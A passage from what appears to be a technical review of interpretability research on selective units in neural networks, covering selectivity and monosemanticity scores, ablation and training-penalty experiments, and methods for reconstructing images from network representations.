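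In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters approved 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they approved 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human descriptions. A unit can score badly because its concept is missing from the Broden dataset.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the activation space do. Rotating a layer's representation could destroy the matches without making the classes harder to separate. In the convolutional layers they studied, selectivity was therefore a property of the individual units rather than of the representation as a whole.

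### Ruling out chance

If enough units are tested, some will appear selective by chance. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to find units in language models that respond to descriptions of one personality trait. They used 60 questionnaire statements covering five traits, and selected the 1,000 highest-scoring units for each trait in an 8-billion-parameter model. The selected units were concentrated in two bands of layers. But a model of that size has hundreds of thousands of MLP units, so some will rank 60 statements fairly well by chance.

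The selected sets also overlapped much less than random sets would. The method partly explains this, because a unit that ranks the statements about one trait first can't also rank those about another first.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, proposed an index with a null distribution, which describes the scores to expect if no unit had a preferred concept. They first compute the mutual information between every unit and every concept. For a given unit and concept, p is the share of units whose mutual information with that concept is at least as high. Then

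saliency = −log p

selectivity = (saliency for this concept) / (sum of the unit's saliencies for all concepts).

Suppose a unit ranks first among 1,000 units for cups and in the middle for each of nine other classes. Its saliency is −log 0.001 = 6.9 for cups and −log 0.5 = 0.69 for each of the others. Its selectivity is 6.9 / (6.9 + 9 × 0.69) = 0.53.

With C concepts, the probability of a selectivity of at least s under the null distribution is (1 − s)^(C−1). Here that is 0.47⁹, or about 0.001. A search through 1,000 units and ten concepts covers 10,000 pairs, with two tests for each, so Knauer and Rodner multiply the probability by 20,000. After this correction, the result is far from significant. Unit C would have low saliency in any network where many units provide more than 0.03 bits about cups.

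They applied the index to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital emergency records as inputs and categories of diagnosis as concepts. For each of four prediction tasks, they examined the unit-concept pair with the best balance of saliency and selectivity, and two of the four pairs were significant. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations, so they found no unit that responded almost exclusively to one concept.

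The null distribution assumes that scores are independent across units and across concepts. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this ignores the network's layers and the hierarchy of diagnoses. Their index also tends to give higher scores when the list of concepts is shorter, so scores from different lists are not comparable.

### Monosemanticity scores

The indices above can only find concepts that someone has labelled. A monosemanticity score instead measures whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced such a score for images. It rescales a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and uses a second network to measure the similarity of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

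MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ,

where aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images n and m, and the sums cover all pairs of different images.

Suppose a test set contains two parrots, a ruler and a phone. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.1. A unit whose activation is 1 on both parrots and 0 on the rest scores 0.9. A unit that responds to one parrot and the ruler scores 0.1.

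The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. This would give the parrot unit a score of only 0.9/6 = 0.15, and any unit that responds to few images a score close to zero. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for such units, so its calculations must have used the total weight.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of images, each made up of images that strongly activated one unit, and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

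CLIP's best units scored 0.01. When one type of sparse autoencoder trained on the same layers had no more entries than the layer had units, its best entry scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. With 64 times as many entries, its best entry scored 1.00 in every layer.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In all but one of the layers tested, the CLIP "units" were coordinates of the residual stream, and there was little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Rescaling also puts these coordinates at a disadvantage. If a coordinate takes positive and negative values in a bell-shaped distribution, most images end up near the middle of the 0-to-1 range. Every pair of images then has a sizeable weight, and the score stays close to the average similarity of all the images, even if the images with the strongest activations have a lot in common. Sparse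 autoencoders avoid this problem because most of their entries are exactly zero on most images.

A high monosemanticity score can also mislead, because a dictionary entry that responded to only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The score therefore doesn't identify a unit like C, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain one.

A simpler score can be used if the groups in the data are known. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) square a unit's activations, average them within each group, and compute the share that comes from one group. They trained small networks on artificial data with 25 groups and looked for units whose incoming weights pointed towards the features of one group. In ReLU networks, these units had an average score of 0.65. About a third got no more than half of their squared activation from that group,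 so a unit's weights are not a reliable guide to its selectivity.

### Word form and meaning

Language adds a further difficulty, because inputs can share a word without sharing a meaning. A unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers might seem to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may only detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with pairs of sentences in which the target words had the same or different forms and the same or different meanings. They recorded the MLP units at the target word and measured how similar the two sets of activations were. Their index of the effect of word form is

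R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning),

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. Above 0, a shared word produces more similarity than a shared meaning.

Averaged over layers, R was positive in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning, and R was 0.45. The effect weakened across GPT-2's layers, with R falling from 0.74 in the first to 0.29 in the last. Some of the effect is unavoidable in models like GPT-2, which process text from left to right. When such a model processes "bank" in "the bank of the river", it hasn't yet processed "river", which settles the meaning.

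In sparse autoencoders, between 18% and 36% of the dictionary entries that were active for words with two meanings still responded about equally to both, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. Quadrupling the dictionary's size hardly changed the proportion in GPT-2. One entry responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", although its automatically generated label was about adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale. These percentages are approximate because there were only about ten sentences for each meaning, which makes small differences in activation hard to detect.

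Word form can therefore bias a score in either direction. A measure that counts meanings may class a word detector as polysemantic, while a measure based on the similarity of the activating texts may class it as a clean concept because those texts all contain the same word. Ait Hou and Hwa's correction for the first error changed the classification of only 6.5% to 10.4% of the units flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2. They describe this as a conservative lower bound, but it suggests that most apparent polysemanticity has other causes. Anyone scoring a language model's features should include sentences that use the same word in different senses.

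### Units that recur across models

Separately trained networks could each develop their own selective units, or they could arrive at the same ones. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for units that recur in different models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. For two language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens. Because the models may split words differently, average each unit's activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.
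2. Compute the Pearson correlation between every MLP unit in one model and every MLP unit in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best match.

They applied this to four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, pairing models of similar size. For vision, they matched image generators with image-recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images.

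The number of matched units grew with model size as

matched units = c × Nᵅ,

where N is the number of units per model and c is a constant. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so they make up a smaller share of the total.

A comparison within one family, Pythia, shows the pattern with the training data held fixed. Dravid and colleagues matched two copies of each model that had started from different random weights:

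| Parameters | Units | Matched before training | Matched after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

After training, the exponent was 0.68. Before training, there were few matches and no consistent growth, even though the larger models had many more units. Untrained versions of the networks in the main experiments gave the same result. In another control, the researchers scrambled the order of one trained model's activations so that the two models' responses were no longer paired by input, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained at any size. The growth therefore depends on what the networks learned, not on the matching procedure.

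The exact form of the growth is less certain. The curves fit the data closely, with R² around 0.99, but each was fitted to only three to six model sizes. The procedure also sets no minimum correlation, so a pair can count as a match even if the two units are only weakly correlated. Accepting more than one best match per unit raised the counts but left the exponents in a similar range. One family of vision models, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect this is because its training places extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

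Matched units became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed unselective or became less selective. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in three ways, none of which was the class selectivity index.

For language models, they compared each unit's output weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. If a unit had a similarity of 1 with one token and 0 with 999 others, its excess kurtosis would be about 995. The average rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for the others. This score describes which tokens a unit promotes, not which inputs activate it.

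For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit, with maps of where it responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of "yes" answers rose with size for matched units and fell for the others. To test GPT-5.4 as a judge, they asked it to predict from the same 20 images which of ten new images would activate the unit. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

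The third score was the excess kurtosis of a unit's values before the nonlinear function, which can be computed for both kinds of model. It showed a similar divergence. But kurtosis is also high for a unit that responds strongly to a few unrelated inputs, so this score can't distinguish such a unit from one that responds to a single rare concept. Matching may favour units with high kurtosis, because a few extreme values can dominate a correlation. That could explain why matched units score higher, though not why the gap widens with size.

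Dravid and colleagues attribute both trends to features competing for a limited number of units. They also caution that monosemanticity has no agreed definition. For example, a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if mammals count as one concept, but polysemantic if each species is a separate concept.

One of their experiments tested for misses as well as false alarms. They used other text to choose a matched unit in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters that seemed to respond to the programming language JavaScript. They then ranked a collection of functions in six languages by the unit's average activation, and selected from the top until they had as much code as the collection contained in JavaScript. The F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 0.98. An unmatched unit from the same layer, chosen by the same rule, scored 0.09, and random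 selection scored 0.06. The result covers one hand-picked unit and contrasts JavaScript with only five other languages, but a unit like C would have failed the test.

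## Selectivity tested by removing or suppressing selective units

Even if a unit responds only to cups, the network may not need it to recognize cups. To find out whether selective units matter, researchers have removed them from trained networks and have also trained networks with a penalty that keeps selectivity from developing.

### Removing units from trained networks

Morcos and colleagues ablated units by setting their activations to zero in three networks: a perceptron with two hidden layers for MNIST, a convolutional network with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet with 50 layers for ImageNet. They treated each feature map as one unit.

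They first asked how much a network depends on any small set of units. They trained some copies on the true labels and others on data with a fraction of the labels shuffled. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorizing the images. They then removed more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, since no network can predict shuffled labels for new ones. Accuracy fell from near 100% to chance in every network, but it fell faster in those that had memorized labels.

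The area under such a curve summarizes it in one number. Suppose one network's accuracy is 100%, 95%, 80%, 50% and 10% after losing none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its units, while another's is 100%, 60%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The areas are 0.70 and 0.40, so the second network depends more heavily on each unit. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, those with larger areas tended to do better on new images. Among another 192 networks trained with varied settings, the rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914.

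Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's class selectivity index with the damage from removing only that unit, measured by test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage came mainly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth may also have contributed, because selectivity rose with depth while ablation did more damage in early layers, which produces a negative correlation when all the layers are pooled. The safer conclusion is that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units may be harmful, partly because batch normalization made networks both less selective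 and more robust to ablation. But this evidence is indirect, since batch normalization changes much else about training.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. In one of their networks, an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 23/365 ≈ 0.06 points.

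Other units had effects similar to the bed unit's. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, although no single removal changed overall accuracy by as much as one point. When the researchers removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, five removals lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

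The largest of 365 class drops will usually be above zero by chance, even for an unimportant unit. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on random directions, by rotating the layer's representation, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. The largest class drops were smaller for random directions than for real units, so chance alone doesn't explain the damage.

The link between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it is weaker than the examples suggest. Removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class and slightly less to overall accuracy. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of about 0.22 for the first effect and calls it relatively weak, because many highly selective units were unimportant even for single classes. Selectivity was more useful for predicting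 which class would be worst affected. A classifier trained on the selectivity scores of units from three networks identified that class for 38% of units in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

Removing a unit can improve performance on some classes. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) examined 597 units in AlexNet that were more selective than the median and whose removal improved overall performance. Removing them still slightly worsened performance on the category each unit was selective for. A likely reason is that a unit selective for cups, for example, also responds to some bowls, so removing it makes the network misclassify a few more cups but corrects a larger number of mistakes on bowls.

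### What ablation leaves unanswered

The results of Morcos and Zhou are compatible, but neither shows whether a network needs to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give two reasons. The first is that training adjusts every later weight with the unit present. Removing the unit shows how much this particular network depends on it, but a network trained without such units might have learned another solution and performed just as well.

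The second reason is redundancy. Suppose two units both detect cups and the next layer needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, so each looks unimportant, but removing both would leave the network unable to recognize cups. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found several units representing the same feature. Leavitt and Morcos also cite work by Rana Ali Amjad and others in which removing single units made selectivity look unimportant, but removing groups suggested that it was beneficial.

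### Penalizing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by controlling selectivity while the network learned. The class selectivity index is differentiable, so they could add it to the loss that training minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy − α μ_SI.

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. μ_SI is the average selectivity index, taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective. The researchers choose α, which penalizes selectivity when negative and rewards it when positive. With α = −1, a network that lowers its average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces its loss by 0.13 if its cross-entropy stays the same.

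They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. Without the extra term, ResNet18 trained on the 200 classes of small photographs in Tiny ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was a third of its original level and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy by increasing amounts.

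The penalty did not improve accuracy in the other networks, but it did little harm. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two points. In a network based on VGG16, a fivefold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by half a point, and a tenfold reduction lowered it by about one point.

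Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 it fell to about 25%. The decline was steeper in ResNet20, where many units also died. Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers replaced ReLU with a version that keeps units from dying. They also checked whether units had raised their scores by becoming inactive on almost all images, like unit C in the previous section, but most units were still active on at least 80% of the images after accuracy had dropped.

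Any strong extra term can interfere with learning, so the harm from large values of α is by itself only weak evidence about selectivity. Comparing networks penalized for selectivity with networks rewarded for it is more informative. With the same weight of 2 on the extra term, the penalized networks were about 6 points more accurate.

The penalty applies to single units, so a network might avoid it by moving the same selectivity into directions that combine several units. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that gave the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the selectivity had not simply moved into such directions. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed, so combinations of units there could still hold a good deal of class selectivity. The test also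 rules out the possibility that networks avoided the penalty just by adding a constant to a unit's activations, because the researchers subtracted each direction's minimum before scoring it.

Meta AI (2020), in a plain-language account of this work, asks whether selectivity helps drive a network's performance, like a car's engine, or is a by-product, like its exhaust. The experiments suggest that it is a by-product in these image classifiers, but they don't explain why networks become selective.

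### Selectivity early in training

Selective units may help only at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Average selectivity jumped in every part of the network during the first epoch. It then fell rapidly in the early and middle layers over the next three to five epochs, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

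Removing selective units from the early and middle layers did more damage during those first epochs than later on. Even then it did less damage than removing random units, so this result alone is not strong evidence that the selective units were especially important. In the last group of layers, however, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments with the same penalty that Leavitt and Morcos used. When Ranadive and colleagues applied it to the early and middle layers from the start of training, the final network was significantly less accurate. When they waited until epoch 5, the final accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. They suspect that the network starts out close to linear, so early layers can pass rough guesses about the class almost directly to the output. In support of this, the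 representations in early and late layers were very similar at first and diverged later.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion, since Leavitt and Morcos had penalized selectivity from the start and seen ResNet18 improve. The two experiments differ in network size, dataset and the layers penalized, and it is unclear which difference matters. Together they suggest that a trained classifier can do without much of the selectivity in its early and middle layers, but that a large network may need some of it to learn well.

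### The effect on robustness

Penalizing selectivity also made ResNet18 more accurate on corrupted images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested the network on versions of Tiny ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Average accuracy rose from 13.5% without a penalty to 17% at α = −2, and improved for all 15 kinds. The result was similar after they allowed for differences in accuracy on clean images.

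Adversarial changes gave the opposite result, and less selective networks were easier to fool. An attacker calculates these small pixel changes from the network's gradients to cause a mistake. The outputs of less selective networks changed more in response to small changes in the input, and their units reacted more consistently from one image to the next, which may give an attacker more to exploit.

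The relationship also held when networks were trained for robustness and their selectivity was measured. Training on mixtures of augmented images, which makes networks more robust to corruption, lowered their selectivity, while training on adversarial images raised it. Accuracy on corrupted images is one measure of invariance, so whether lower selectivity goes with more invariance depends on how the images change.

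### Orientation and colour

All the tests so far concern selectivity for classes, but a unit may instead be selective for a low-level property, such as the angle of an edge. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Jumpei Ukita found in 2018 that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units generalized better. Removing highly orientation-selective units also did more damage than removing units with little preference for any angle. This is the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues found for class selectivity.

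The two results need not conflict. A unit that detects vertical edges can help recognize hundreds of classes, so losing it may hurt them all, while a unit that responds only to cups is of little use for anything else. In vision transformers, *IRIS* (2026) found that early and middle layers gained orientation-selective units during training while deeper layers lost selectivity. That fits the idea that orientation-selective units play a general role in early processing, but their presence doesn't show that the network needs them.

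The units most sensitive to a low-level property are not always the most important. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compared standard networks with networks whose training imitated visual development. In the second group, removing the first-layer units least sensitive to colour did more damage than removing the most sensitive ones, and the difference was larger than in the standard networks. A unit's importance therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the property.

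### Units that linear probes pick out

Researchers often look for important units by fitting a linear probe and noting which units it relies on. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether a network relies on the same units. They worked with AlexNet and three other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and their procedure for each layer and class was as follows:

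1. Compute each unit's average activation for the class and for other classes.
2. Take the difference between the two averages as the unit's selectivity, and its overall average as its magnitude.
3. Sort the units into four bands by selectivity, and divide each band into four by magnitude. This gives 16 groups of equal size.
4. Fit a probe to each group to see how well it identifies the class.
5. Remove the group from the network and record how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of possible answers.

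Probes worked best on the groups at the two extremes of selectivity, which responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. Removing the groups that responded much less did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Most of the damage came from removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. In one AlexNet layer, removing that group lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

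The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, disabling the same group still did the most damage, but disabling other groups had an effect too.

These results suggest one reason why Morcos and colleagues found such a weak relationship. Their index is a ratio, so it ignores magnitude. A unit that averages 0.9 for cups and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.80, and so does a unit that averages 0.009 and 0.001, although the second has far less influence on the next layer unless its outgoing weights are very large. However, part of the effect of magnitude may come from the method, because setting a very active unit to zero greatly changes the next layer's input even if the unit carries little information. Replacing the unit's activation with its average would help separate the effect of this change from the effect of losing the unit's information.

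Selectivity may thus predict more when combined with another property. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) combines it with invariance.

### Selective neurons in language models

The closest test in language models comes from Ait Hou and Hwa, who selected neurons that respond to one meaning of a word but not to another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. In models of up to 345 million parameters, the shift was three to five times as large as for the same number of random neurons or neurons that respond to both meanings. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large. The shifts were tiny in absolute terms, as expected from removing about 50 neurons out of thousands.

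The damage was also specific. In GPT-2, removing neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other meaning. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result for image classes.

Two other experiments found large effects, but they did not choose neurons by selectivity. Dravid and colleagues removed 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, choosing those that matched neurons in GPT-2. Perplexity rose far more than when they removed the same number of unmatched neurons from each layer. Matched neurons tend to be more selective, but they may also differ in other ways, such as how active they are.

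*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks. For each task, it selected the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution patching, a quick linear estimate of how much each neuron affects the output. Removing the neurons selected for one language task reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models then made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. When neurons selected for physical reasoning were removed, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is good evidence that different neurons support different abilities. But because the neurons were selected for their estimated importance, the results can't show that a selective response predicts importance.

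Other results were weaker. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), setting neurons associated with syntax to zero lowered accuracy on the targeted constructions by at most about 3% when there was no priming from another language. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons selective for roles such as the agent (the one who performs an action) before further training. In the three smaller models, the overall F1 score changed by between −1.2 and 0.4 points. In the largest, removing the agent neurons raised the score from 5.4% to 11.2%, which the paper attributes to interference between roles. These scores are low and each comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

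Testing one neuron at a time may be uninformative in language models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by their measured importance for reasoning, separately on two halves of the same data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.059 for single neurons, barely above chance, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. If a neuron's measured importance changes this much with the choice of examples, a weak correlation between importance and selectivity could reflect noise.

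The older finding that selective units matter no more than others doesn't fully hold for language models. Small groups of meaning-selective neurons mattered more than comparable groups, though the advantage was much smaller in the largest models tested. These experiments removed only neurons, and entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may behave differently. They also didn't penalize selectivity during training, so they can't show whether a language model could learn equally well without selective neurons.

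## Invertibility of vision networks: reconstructing the image

Removing a unit shows whether a network relies on it, but a layer may also hold information that the network never uses. Inversion, which means recovering an image from its representation, is one way to find out what a layer holds. If different images always give different representations, the layer is injective and recovery is possible in principle. In practice, researchers also need a method for finding the image, and the result depends on both the method and the layer.

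### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat inversion as a search. Let Φ(x) be a layer's representation of an image x, and let Φ₀ be the representation of the original image. They look for the image that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term is small when the two representations match. R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total, while the network's weights stay fixed.

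The penalty has two parts. One keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to this sum, while the same change in four equal steps adds 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. The penalty therefore favours smooth images. This smoothing removes isolated spikes but also softens edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a network nearly identical to AlexNet, using 100 photographs. The convolutional layers produced faithful copies that became fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers produced images with rearranged parts, and a picture of one flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes in different places. Repeating the inversion from different noise can produce a different image, so comparing the results shows which changes to an image barely affect the layer's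 output.

The natural look of these images comes partly from the penalty. At the last layer, a penalty 100 times weaker reduced the average mismatch from 8.5% to 5.3%. But with a considerably weaker penalty, the images barely resembled photographs.

### Training a decoder

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the image from the representation by minimizing the squared error in the pixels. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the natural images that share the representation, weighted by how common they are.

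Suppose a layer encodes the presence of a car but not its colour, and half of all cars are red and half are blue. In RGB, the two colours are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Always predicting red gives a squared error of 0 for half the cars and 2 for the other half, which averages 1. Predicting purple, (1/2, 0, 1/2), gives an error of 1/2 every time, so the decoder learns to reconstruct the cars as purple. In the same way, uncertainty about an object's position produces blur, so the amount of blur indicates how invariant the representation is to position.

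The search produced sharper images from AlexNet's last layers but lost the original colours and positions. The decoder produced blurry images with the right colours and roughly the right positions, even from the 1,000 class scores. This is probably because colour and position affect these representations only slightly, so the search can get them wrong and still achieve a close match, while a decoder can learn to use the small differences. The search is therefore better for showing which changes barely affect a layer, and the decoder is better for showing what someone could still infer from it.

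Dosovitskiy and Brox found that most of the information in the class scores was in the small ones, since reconstructions depended little on the five largest. In the first fully connected layer, giving all the active units the same value hardly changed the reconstruction, so knowing which units were active was almost enough to reconstruct the image.

The reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. To test whether the sizes of the layers explained this increase, the researchers trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder to reconstruct images. The errors for the higher layers were then much lower, so training AlexNet to classify had caused much of their original error.

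### Detail supplied by the prior

A decoder also learns what photographs usually look like, and this knowledge, called a prior, can supply detail that the representation has lost. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, an older hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges. They computed it from greyscale images, so it contained no colour. The decoder still produced colour images, often with the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. Elsewhere it left areas grey or coloured them wrongly.

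Unusual images help to separate the decoder's prior from the information in the representation. The researchers changed a red apple's hue to green or blue, and the decoder recovered the colour from AlexNet's final layer. Apples are almost never blue, so a prior about apples can't explain the blue reconstruction, and the representation must have carried the colour.

The problem is greater with recent decoders based on image generators. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) contrasts decoders trained on squared error, which return a blurry average, with generative ones, which can return several different images for the same representation. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, guides a pretrained image generator (a diffusion model) with a layer's feature maps. In the car example, an ideal generative decoder would produce a red car half the time and a blue car the other half.

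Each of these images would be sharp, so a single image doesn't show which details the generator has invented. Comparing several reveals the uncertain details, but not those that the generator always fills in the same way, such as a blue sky. FIA-Flow, another 2026 method, doesn't allow even this comparison because, according to *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, it returns only one image per representation.

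### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers score reconstructions in several ways, and each can mislead:

| Score | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Representation error | The representations of the two images | The images may look nothing alike |
| Pixel error | The images, pixel by pixel | Blur can score better than a sharp image that is slightly misplaced |
| Structural similarity | Brightness, contrast and pattern | Small shifts still lower the score |
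| Perceptual distance | The images' representations in another network | It misses differences that the other network ignores |
| Human recognition | The object people see and the correct one | A poor copy may still be recognizable |

Mahendran and Vedaldi reported representation error, which was 10.0% for the first layer and 8.5% for the last. The last layer was easier to invert by this score, although the images reconstructed from it were much less like the originals.

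Pixel error has the opposite bias. If an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with values of 0 and 1, a perfect copy shifted by one pixel is wrong by 1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 1. A uniform grey image is wrong by 1/2 everywhere, so its error is only 1/4. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this effect in the lower layers, where the search produced somewhat sharper images than the decoder but had a much higher pixel error.

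The invertibility score that best predicted accuracy in Tsai and Cox's random networks was based on structural similarity. Their search did not penalize unnatural images, so its scores are not comparable with those of a method with a strong image prior.

### Why a convolutional layer can be nearly invertible

In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why researchers could recover images from convolutional networks so well. They analysed a single layer with random filters.

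ReLU sets negative values to zero, but the information in them is preserved if every filter w has an opposite, −w. If w·x is −3, ReLU gives 0 for w and 3 for −w, and subtracting the second from the first restores −3. Trained filters often come in roughly opposite pairs.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a region, does lose information. The theory therefore assumes that the image is a sum of a few filter patterns, with each filter's pattern appearing at most once. Let z list the strengths of the patterns, and let W be the matrix whose rows are the filters at every position, so that x = Wᵀz. Gilbert and colleagues proved that large enough random filters will, with high probability, nearly preserve the length of z:

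(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

When δ is small, the patterns interfere little with one another. Someone can then rebuild the image by adding the patterns back together, each multiplied by the value that survived pooling. If the same δ also holds for sums of two such images, the relative error of the result is at most

5δ/(1 − δ) × √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 28%. Once δ exceeds about 0.15, the bound is above 100%, which is worse than the error of a blank image. The guarantee is therefore useful only when δ is small.

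Gilbert and colleagues then tested a trained network, the 16-layer VGGNet. In one late layer, δ was roughly 0.05 or less, even though the trained filters resembled one another more than the theory assumes. The researchers had less success reconstructing the activations of four pooling layers. They scaled the reconstructions to the length of the original activations, so an error of 0 would be perfect and 1.41 would mean no relationship. With trained filters, the errors were between 0.90 and 1.05, equivalent to cosine similarities of only about 0.45 to 0.60.

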